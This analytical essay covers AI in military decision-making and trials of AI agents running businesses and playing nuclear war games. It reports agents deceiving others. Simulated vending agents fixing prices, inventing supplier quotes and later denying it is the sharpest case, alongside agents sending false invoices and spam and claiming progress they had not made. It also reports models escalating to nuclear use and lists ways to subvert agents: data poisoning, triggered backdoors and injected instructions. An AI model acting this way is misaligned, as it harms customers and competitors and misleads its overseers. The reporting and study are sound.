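Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A simple game shows why his question is difficult. Suppose two states each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks or delegate it to AI. If one state is faster, it gains 4 points and the other loses 4. If only one state delegates, both also lose 1 point for the risk of accidents, since a stray attack can start a war that harms both. If both delegate, each loses 2 points instead of 1, because their systems can also provoke each other. State A's result comes first in each cell.

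| | State B keeps approval | State B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **State A delegates** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Whatever B does, State A does better by delegating. It gets 3 instead of 0 if B keeps approval, and −2 instead of −5 if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get −2, although each would get 0 if both kept approval. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

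A shared fear of accidents changes the result. Suppose both governments believe that accidents would lower each state's payoff by 5 points if one state delegated and by 8 if both did. A state that delegates alone now gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both keep human approval. If its rival delegates, however, it gets −9 by keeping approval and −8 by delegating too. Each state therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and the only reason to delegate is fear that the other will. With these numbers, a state should keep human approval if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. The fear has to be shared, because a rival that thinks accidents would do little harm will delegate anyway, and the more cautious state will follow.

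If both states expected to lose 12 points each to accidents when both delegated, each would do better to keep human approval whatever its rival did. Scharre sees nuclear launch decisions this way. If Washington thinks it unwise to automate them, the fact that another country has done so is no reason to follow. He compares this with biological weapons, which the United States gave up because they could too easily harm their user, even though other countries may have secret programmes.

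Verified limits can also work, even with the original numbers. Suppose two states agree to keep human approval, and one cheats. If inspectors discover this before the cheater can use its advantage, the rival delegates too, and the cheater gets −2 instead of 3. A state then gains by cheating, on average, only if the inspectors have less than a 60% chance of discovering it in time.

That standard would be hard to meet for software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but, as Scharre says, whether a person controls a weapon depends on code and procedures that no state wants to reveal. A state could also change its software after the inspectors left. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine), a set of policy briefs for the Australian government, the nuclear scholar Benjamin Zala instead recommends informal measures, including regular talks about red lines and moratoriums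 that states adopt on their own. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the version of the game where states copy each other, such steps could make each side more than 50% confident that the other won't delegate. They would do little in the original game, where a state gains by delegating even when it is certain that its rival won't.

The game assumes that each state makes one choice for its whole force, but a navy can automate missile defence and still require approval for bombing. It also treats a state as a single decision-maker, although services within a state can differ over automation. The US Air Force, where being a pilot is an important identity, has its Reaper drone pilots wear flight suits on the ground. The Army cares less about pilots and, according to Scharre, uses more automation in drones from the same manufacturer. Most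 importantly, the game assumes that a faster force beats a slower one even if the faster force makes worse decisions. If speed were worth only half a point in the original game, both states would keep human approval.

### Obedient forces and subverted ones

Some rulers might want automated forces even without a foreign rival. During the Soviet coup of 1991, commanders refused orders to attack that always-obedient machines would have carried out. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) explain part of the attraction in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, a Brookings Institution paper. If people can specify in advance exactly when to take an action, one decision by a commander can govern many situations, which encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top.

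This motive weakens arms control. Suppose a ruler values obedience at 2 points in the version of the game where states copy each other. If the rival keeps human approval, the ruler now gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping human approval too. If the rival delegates, the ruler gets −6 by delegating and −9 by keeping human approval. The ruler delegates in both cases, so reassurance from abroad no longer helps.

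But an army that cannot refuse its ruler may also be unable to refuse someone who has taken over its software. In its paper, Scale AI lists several ways to subvert military agents. An attacker could poison their training data, plant hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates, or put instructions in an email or intelligence report that an agent will read. Scale AI concedes that language models don't reliably separate instructions from information.

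Suppose a ruler has 100 human-led units, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing a terrible order. About ten will refuse, and the rest will probably be enough. Now suppose the ruler replaces them with 100 copies of one AI model, and there is a 1% chance that someone has subverted it. The ruler will probably lose no units, but could lose all 100 at once. A ruler who fears this might buy models from several suppliers or keep some human troops to guard against the machines, so coup-proofing could preserve human units even after AI systems fight better than people do.

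### Why cheap prediction could make people more important

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond to observing, orienting, deciding and acting in Boyd's cycle. They define prediction as filling in missing information, while judgement means determining what outcomes are worth. They regard modern AI as a cheap form of prediction, and argue that it will increase demand for good data and human judgement, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

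For example, suppose an AI system predicts that a vehicle is 90% likely to be hostile. Whether to fire also depends on how bad it would be to hit civilians compared with letting an enemy escape, which the prediction doesn't measure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a soldier should fire when the probability is above 50%. If hitting civilians is nine times as bad, the probability needs to be above 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 99%.

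If a system finds 100 vehicles a day instead of ten, the ratio matters ten times as often. An officer can set it once and let the machine apply it if the same ratio suits every vehicle. But if the right ratio depends on whether a school is nearby or a ceasefire is due tomorrow, someone may have to consider each vehicle separately.

Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect automation to depend on the task. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so AI could fully automate many of their tasks. Where goals are clear but data is scarce, automation is dangerous, because a weapon can assign high confidence to the wrong target and attack it. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines should work together. Strategy and command combine scarce data with difficult judgements, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to keep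 the advantage there.

They also appeal to history. Industrial machines automated much of the acting step, and digital sensors and networks later automated much of the observing. Each change created more work in other parts of the cycle, and the volume of information from digital sensors contributed to larger headquarters and better-educated staffs. This is decent evidence that automating one step moves people to another, but they may have nowhere to move if AI can eventually do every step.

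Data about war is scarce because major wars are rare and differ from one another. Scharre points out that nobody has training data for a surprise nuclear attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a system meant to predict such an attack from indicators such as how much blood American blood banks were storing. KGB agents had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had found anything, so they filled the system with bogus data.

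Enemies also try to make predictions fail, and an AI system that works well gives them a reason to change how they fight. If AI gets good at recognising tanks, the enemy can build decoys, disguise its tanks or fight without them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such opponents to attack human judgement too, by spreading disinformation, dividing alliances and presenting morally controversial targets.

Even with perfect data, people would disagree about what a war is for. Allies may want different things, and a government may keep its aims vague to hold a coalition together. A drone can learn to tell a rifle from a rake, in Scharre's example, but a man with a rifle may not be an enemy if local civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect junior soldiers to make more of these judgements, which will require them to understand politics and to reconfigure their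 AI systems when something unforeseen happens.

Political control gets harder as a result. A software threshold can determine whom an army kills, so civilian leaders have to understand technical settings, and officers have to discuss political aims. More people can then block a decision or blame each other for a bad one. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this could make wars longer and less decisive, the opposite of what most writers on AI expect. There is some evidence for this in Ukraine, where drones let defenders see attackers gathering. According to Scharre, this helps keep the front lines static. Individual fights could still become very fast, even if the war as a whole is slow.

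The theory explains why someone must choose the aims, but it explains less about how many people that requires. One general could set the rules for 10,000 drones, and then nobody would make decisions during the battle. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) adds that armies at war may lack the good data and clear judgement that AI needs. That is a reason to expect automated forces to perform badly, but a government could build them anyway.

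### The agentic warfare thesis

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about systems that made predictions and left the aims to people. Newer AI systems can read a commander's stated aims, propose several plans and discuss the trade-offs between them. In a paper, Scale AI argues that teams of such AI agents will transform command, and it calls this thesis "agentic warfare". Agents would offer the first interpretation of events and the first set of options, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk".

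Its main example is Thunderforge, a planning system that Scale AI is building under a prototype contract with the Pentagon. Planners ask questions in ordinary language, and agents run military simulations and summarise the results. Today, specialists operate these simulations, which can take days, so staffs often drop them in a crisis. With agents, a staff could test thousands of variations on a plan and rerun them as circumstances changed. In the longer term, Scale AI expects agents to perform many functions of the intelligence, operations and planning staffs and to weigh trade-offs themselves. It also imagines "living plans" that update from live sensor data, but says that these are not yet possible.

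Scale AI has a strong commercial interest in this argument. Its product page contrasts human decisions "in days" with agent-assisted ones in minutes, and ASDNews' *BAE and Scale AI Combine Forces to Bring Agentic AI* (2026) reports a deal to put Scale AI's agents on American military platforms. The company has also helped bring the argument to think tanks. Jensen and Strohmeyer wrote *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* with support from the Pentagon's AI office, and Strohmeyer is Scale AI's director of agentic warfare and strategy.

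Scale AI may have a stake in the argument, but it has identified a weakness in the sceptical theory, which is that judgement doesn't have to be left to people. An AI system could use a commander's orders and earlier choices to predict what she would want, and in familiar situations it might often be right. An agent that drafts three plans has already judged which risks are acceptable and which alternatives deserve attention. If the commander picks one of the three, she keeps formal authority, but the agent may hold much of the real authority. Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast of people and machines planning together can therefore come true even if most decisions pass through AI.

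The paper also sets limits a sceptic could accept. It would give machines more freedom over effects that are urgent, tightly bounded or largely reversible, and predicts that attacks on individuals, urban operations and escalation will need a direct human decision even if this takes longer. Its slogan about moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop" is less radical than it can sound, because Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, which announces the paper, use "in the loop" to mean manually reviewing every piece of data. A commander who stops doing that but still has to approve each plan remains in the loop in the usual sense.

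The weakest part of the reply is its assumption that more simulation gives better knowledge. Suppose a simulated plan succeeds in 80% of runs. The standard error from chance is about 4 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.4 with 10,000. But if the simulation is wrong about whether the enemy will keep fighting, extra runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. Scharre says that he and many other analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within about 30 days, because they could count weapons but couldn't measure morale or leadership.

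Scale AI also has to show that its agents are reliable. It calls agentic systems "ready for immediate use", but elsewhere says that standard measures of AI reliability are immature and that commanders' confidence still has to be "engineered". It describes a careful test from 2020, in which a Pentagon AI centre tried out software that spots intruders on camera. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did much worse at dawn and dusk, so the centre recommended halving the guard only when conditions were good. Testers could find this weakness because dawn and dusk come every day, but nobody can rehearse the start of a war with China against the real opponent.

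The two theories also make different predictions about staffing, which outsiders could measure. An article on agentic warfare in War on the Rocks predicts that smaller staffs will handle more information, while Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to need more judgement from more people. If headquarters shrank and still performed well in war, that would be strong evidence against the sceptical theory. Scale AI recommends an earlier test, in which planning staffs that use agents compete against staffs that don't. A fair test would let the opposing team try to deceive the agents, and would need judges from organisations that don't sell agents.

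## Trials of AI agents running businesses

Anyone with a few hundred dollars can put an AI agent in charge of a small business. Since 2025, companies have tried this with vending machines, a shop, a café and several online ventures. Researchers also test agents in simulated businesses, where they can compare dozens of models under the same conditions. So far, agents have done much better in simulations than with real customers.

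### A simulated vending machine

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents. An agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, haggles with them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute different goods, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

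Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs mainly wants to know whether a model can stay coherent for that long. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had $11,182, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or switching suppliers.

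The record has risen by about $822 a month. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Astra earns about a quarter of that, and at the same pace the record would take almost five more years to reach it. There is no particular reason for the trend to stay linear, though, and the $63,000 is an estimate, which is weaker evidence than a score from a person who had played.

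### Agents that fix prices

In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each is scored only on its own balance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

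GPT-5.6 Sol averages $9,619 and Opus 5 averages $11,182 when they run the only machine, so competition reduced their results by roughly 23% and 37%. One round is weak evidence, but it fits Narayanan's suspicion that an AI system gives a company little advantage when every rival has one too.

Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had already formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied it. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier versions, and that it had mostly stopped deceiving others and made less money.

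The improvement in behaviour didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, describes Claude Fable 5 inventing a cheaper quote from a competing distributor to push a supplier's price down. The model also planned to make a rival a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies. When competing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price collusion, and in other business simulations it formed cartels in nine of twelve runs.

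AI agents can apparently beat their competitors without being dishonest. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. The claim comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was promoting his own company's model but cited Andon Labs' results.

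The agents' behavior also depends on their instructions. Andon Labs tells the single-machine agents that it will judge them only by their bank balance, and a real owner would presumably add that they must obey the law. The cartels are still a problem for Patel's picture, in which competition keeps automated firms honest about their performance. If the agents running rival firms can agree on prices in a few emails, profits no longer show which firm is best.

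### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent's own work is good enough to sell, which the vending machine simulation can't show because the machine sells things that other people made. The index uses 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with Scale Labs. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

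At the index's release, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported higher results for three newer models with better supporting software. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the scores as 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score had risen more than sixfold in eight months, and GPT-6 Astra had not yet been tested.

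A 16% success rate could be close to the point where using AI becomes profitable. Suppose an agency gives every project to Fable 5, and a reviewer who earns $75 an hour needs an hour to judge whether a client would accept each result. She would review about six projects for every acceptable one, at a cost of $466. The average project in the index is worth $600, which leaves $134 for computing. At a 2.5% success rate, she would have to review forty projects for each acceptable one, at a cost of $3,000. The agency would still need people to do the projects that the AI failed, but at the 16% rate it could be reasonable to let the AI try first.

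An older test, TheAgentCompany, is now mainly of historical interest. In December 2024, a team led by Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company with a chat system and simulated colleagues. The best agent completed 24% of them. One agent couldn't find the right colleague in the chat system, so it renamed another user to that colleague's name and continued.

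### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and has the AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

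The gap between those numbers matters a great deal to a business. A simple curve through both points sets the odds of success at 60 minutes divided by the length of the task, so the odds are one to one for an hour-long task and four to one for a 15-minute task. On this curve, the agent would succeed 95% of the time only at tasks of about three minutes, and 99% of the time only at tasks of about 36 seconds. To do hour-long tasks with 99% success, a model would need a 50% horizon of 99 hours. These figures are only illustrative, because METR's data cannot determine the curve precisely at such high success rates. But jobs in which one bad step ruins the result, like those in Kremer's O-ring theory, depend on success rates that high.

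The strongest models now have time horizons of 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that take a person that long. If the set had only five such tasks, one extra success would raise a model's score on them by 20 percentage points and could shift its estimated horizon by many hours.

Even a perfect measurement of an agent's time horizon would be weak evidence of whether it could run a shop. Sixteen hours is two working days, while a manager's job lasts for years. Most of that job consists of short tasks, each well within an agent's horizon, but METR's tasks don't test whether an agent will still follow a rule it wrote months earlier.

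### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how far Vending-Bench's results carry over to the physical world. An agent nicknamed Claudius sold snacks and more unusual goods to the staff. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes both phases of the trial. The shop lost money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

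Andon Labs had a similar experience with its agents that summer. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) called them "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's team regularly intervened. One agent took its Happy Hour so far that it offered customers credits at the reduced price, which amounted to lending them money on terrible terms.

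For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. It gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Procedures were among the most effective changes. Anthropic made the agent research prices and delivery times before answering a request, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but its quotes were more realistic. The better models probably helped too, but Anthropic changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

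Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which brought in no revenue. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

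Seymour refused more than a hundred requests, or about one in nine. Someone who knew only that rate might have thought it was supervising effectively. Anthropic attributes the poor supervision to Seymour and Claudius being the same underlying model, with many of the same blind spots. This is small but direct evidence against the part of Patel's forecast in which copies of one excellent manager oversee everything. A second agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful, and Anthropic credits the clear division of work. Specialisation seems to have helped, while adding a layer of management did little.

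The agents still could not pay suppliers, so they had to check with a person before every purchase. People also stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agents got into trouble. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic had to take back control.

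Anthropic's staff were trying to trick the agent for fun, which most customers wouldn't bother to do, but professional fraudsters would be more persistent. When Anthropic handed the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, it started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish as it went broke. The reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

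### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs made a much larger commitment with Andon Market, a boutique that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna chose the stock, which includes candles, snacks and books about superintelligence. It found painters on Yelp and instructed them by phone. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers, although it didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. Fortune (2026) explains that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

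KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* quoted Luna's forecast of a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn around $500 a day to break even. After four months the shop was down $62,000, an average loss of about $500 a day.

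That figure comes from Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. At the same rate, the remaining $38,000 would last less than three months. The founders plan to keep the shop open for the full three-year lease, which will require $270,000 in rent. Unless sales improve greatly, Andon Labs will have to put in more money, which an ordinary shopkeeper might not be able to do.

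Luna was an extremely lenient employer. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry. It also posted a worker's salary in a public chat channel and sent staff messages late at night. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten its own attendance policy and had to be reminded of it first, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

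How much Luna decides by itself is hard to establish. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes broken tools and uncertainties about strategy to "the Board". An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, particularly when it also serves as publicity for the shop. Andon Labs' staff evaluate Luna's messages to employees and sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift.

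Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages the business and human baristas make the coffee. Fortune describes a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. The agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives an enthusiastic account of the first two weeks. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, puts sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, but sales alone don't show whether the café made money. Distill Intelligence also reports that Mona lost money on an event it accepted for the exposure.

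### Businesses with no human help

Online businesses are a cleaner test than shops of whether an organisation can run without staff, because shops need people to unlock the door. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the research company Bottleneck Labs reports that it gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours, but none earned anything.

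Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then sent strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on the forum Hacker News and sent them spam. Most agents were inactive more than half the time, and Muse once paused itself for over 40 hours. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and closed the accounts. The agents had used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, which was more than each agent's entire budget.

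Andon Labs set stricter rules for a similar trial, which began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. The agents could create sub-agents, but they couldn't contact strangers to find customers, and no person could help them. They had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

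In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three AI models ran fifteen businesses, and every business lost money. The paper lists twelve sales in total, eleven of them by Claude's businesses, whose offerings included printed funeral programmes and a service called Santa Picked Up. Claude's businesses lost $203 on average and Gemini's lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses sold nothing but lost the least, $89 on average, because they spent little on advertising.

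Profit over three days is a flawed score because a new company often has to spend on advertising before anyone has heard of it. Few human founders would be profitable after 77 hours either, so the eleven sales may be a better sign of business ability than Astra's smaller loss. These agents at least didn't send false invoices. Better models or stricter rules could explain this difference between the two trials, but the results aren't enough to tell which.

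The journalist Evan Ratliff tried to staff a whole startup, HurumoAI, with AI agents, including its chief executive. He wrote in Wired in November 2025 that the agents reported progress they had made up and did little until he prompted them. When he joked about a company retreat, they planned it until they had used up their prepaid credits. After he limited their conversations, they produced a working web app that wasted time online on its users' behalf. The agents could fill the company's roles, but Ratliff was still the one who noticed when they had made up their work.

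### Where people still decided

The table places each real trial on the four-step scale, from AI that only advises to AI that makes decisions with no person involved. Several trials span two steps because people kept control of some decisions and left others to the AI.

| Trial | What the agent decided | What people did | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Prices, discounts and replies to customers | Approved purchases, stocked shelves and reversed mistakes | 2 for purchases, 3 for the rest |
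| Andon Market | Stock, prices, schedules, hiring and dismissal | Served customers, monitored messages and answered questions sent to "the Board" | Mostly 3, with some decisions at 2 |
| Stockholm café | Purchasing, hiring and promotions | Made the coffee, while Andon Labs could step in | 3 |
| HurumoAI | Daily work on a product | Set tasks and stopped runaway conversations | 3 |
| Bottleneck Labs' trial | Everything, including whom to bill | Cancelled invoices and closed accounts | 4, with people cleaning up |
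| Make Me a Million-Bench | The business idea, product, website and advertising | Set the rules beforehand | 4 |

Project Vend is the only trial with good evidence of sustained profit, and people had more control over money in it than in any other trial. This does not establish that human approval caused the profit, because Project Vend ran for months and sold to a captive office of curious employees, while the trials at step four lasted about three days and had to find customers from scratch.

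Anthropic's experience suggests that approving purchases isn't enough, because Seymour and Claudius could give away revenue through refunds and credits. A person who checked only the purchases would have missed this.

### Where simulation and reality disagree

Over a simulated year, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000. In a 77-hour trial with real money, a later version of the same model started five businesses and didn't make a sale. The simulation covered a much longer period, but it also removed one of the hardest parts of starting a business, which is finding customers. Simulated people walk past the vending machine and buy from it according to a formula. A new website has no passers-by, and negotiating doesn't help an agent reach people who have never heard of the business.

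The agents were also, surprisingly, more lenient in real shops than in simulations. In simulations, Claude models lied to suppliers and organised cartels. In real shops, other Claude models gave away stock, forgave lateness and agreed to nearly every request. These were different versions with different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact. Anthropic suspects that many of Project Vend's problems come from training models to be helpful, which makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. An employee asking for a day off is much more like the users a model is trained to please than a simulated supplier is, since the supplier is only an obstacle to a higher score.

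Neither kind of trial is therefore a good guide to how an AI manager would behave in a large company. Developers could correct the generosity with stricter instructions, as Anthropic partly did, but stricter instructions to maximise profit might bring back the behaviour seen in the simulations. An owner would want a manager that refuses both to give bad discounts and to join a cartel, and would need both kinds of trial to test for this.

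Real trials also reveal problems that the designer of a vending simulation is unlikely to include, such as an onion law from 1958 or a vote that accidentally replaces the chief executive. Simulations are better for comparing models, because each model faces the same conditions and can repeat the year five times, while Andon Market can go through its first year only once.

### What a shop can show about a large firm

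The losses at Andon Market are weaker evidence against AI managers than they seem. Suppose a boutique like this, with a new brand and high rent, had a 60% chance of losing money in its first four months under a competent human manager, and a 95% chance under an incompetent AI. A loss would then raise the odds that the AI is incompetent by a factor of only about 1.6. Andon Labs would need to compare the shop with similar ones run by humans to learn more from its finances. The record of forgotten policies and unstaffed days is more informative because it describes mistakes that a competent manager would rarely make.

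Publicity distorts the results too. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs and admits that reporting on it helps the company. Some customers come because they have read about the AI, and later AI-run shops wouldn't attract them. The press also prefers to report big successes and failures, so a shop where an agent earned an average profit might never make the news.

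Andon Labs also subsidizes the shop through its engineers' work. They monitor the agents, repair their tools and answer their questions, and their salaries may not appear in the shop's accounts. An engineer earning $200,000 a year who spent a quarter of her time on the shop would add $50,000 to its annual costs, perhaps as much as a human manager would earn. The founders are open about the fact that profit isn't the purpose. They told Observer that they want to measure what agents can and can't do before others put agents in charge.

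An agent at a large company would have some advantages over the agents in these trials. The company already has customers, lawyers and written procedures, and it could give each agent a narrow role. Procedures helped a lot in Project Vend. But a large company's work also has more steps that depend on one another, more people have a reason to deceive its agents, and a mistaken refund policy would cost it millions. The trials don't show whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

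The trials provide more evidence about whether people will route decisions through AI. Andon Labs let an agent, Luna, hire and dismiss people while it was still forgetting its own rules, and the workers accepted it as their boss. Andon Labs wanted to run an experiment, though, and an ordinary owner would have less reason to tolerate the losses. Some authority also stayed with the workers. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" more than in a normal job because Luna forgets things. Luna has the title of manager, but Rivera can see the shelves and the customers, which probably gives her more of the real authority on some days.

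## War games and experiments on military decisions

Andon Labs could put an AI agent in charge of a real shop because a failed shop costs only money. Nobody can run the same trial with an army, so some researchers put language models in charge of invented countries and record how often the models escalate. Others leave people in charge and measure how readily they accept an AI system's advice. The war games are evidence of how a model might use formal authority, and the advice experiments show how much real authority people keep when only they can decide.

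### Models in command

The best-known early war game comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). It tested how five off-the-shelf models behaved in conflicts without human oversight, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Newer models have long since replaced the five tested.

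In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Accounts of the result differ slightly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be, and that their answers change with the scenario.

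Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, built a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

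At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Models threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76% of games, and all-out nuclear war broke out three times. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it lost every match against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its matches. The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and plot. Still, a military staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without deadlines would have expected a cautious adviser.

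The outcome also depended on the opponent. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 finished their game in seven turns, among the fastest in the tournament, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never spiralled into escalation. If these games are any guide, the risk of a flash war between automated forces would depend heavily on which models the two sides used.

### What the rules rewarded

After each turn in Payne's game, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that made concessions while its opponent attacked therefore lost territory, so Payne was partly measuring whether models could work out how to win his game. The rule may also explain why opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. A real leader who gives up an island may save her cities, but saving cities counted for little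 in the game.

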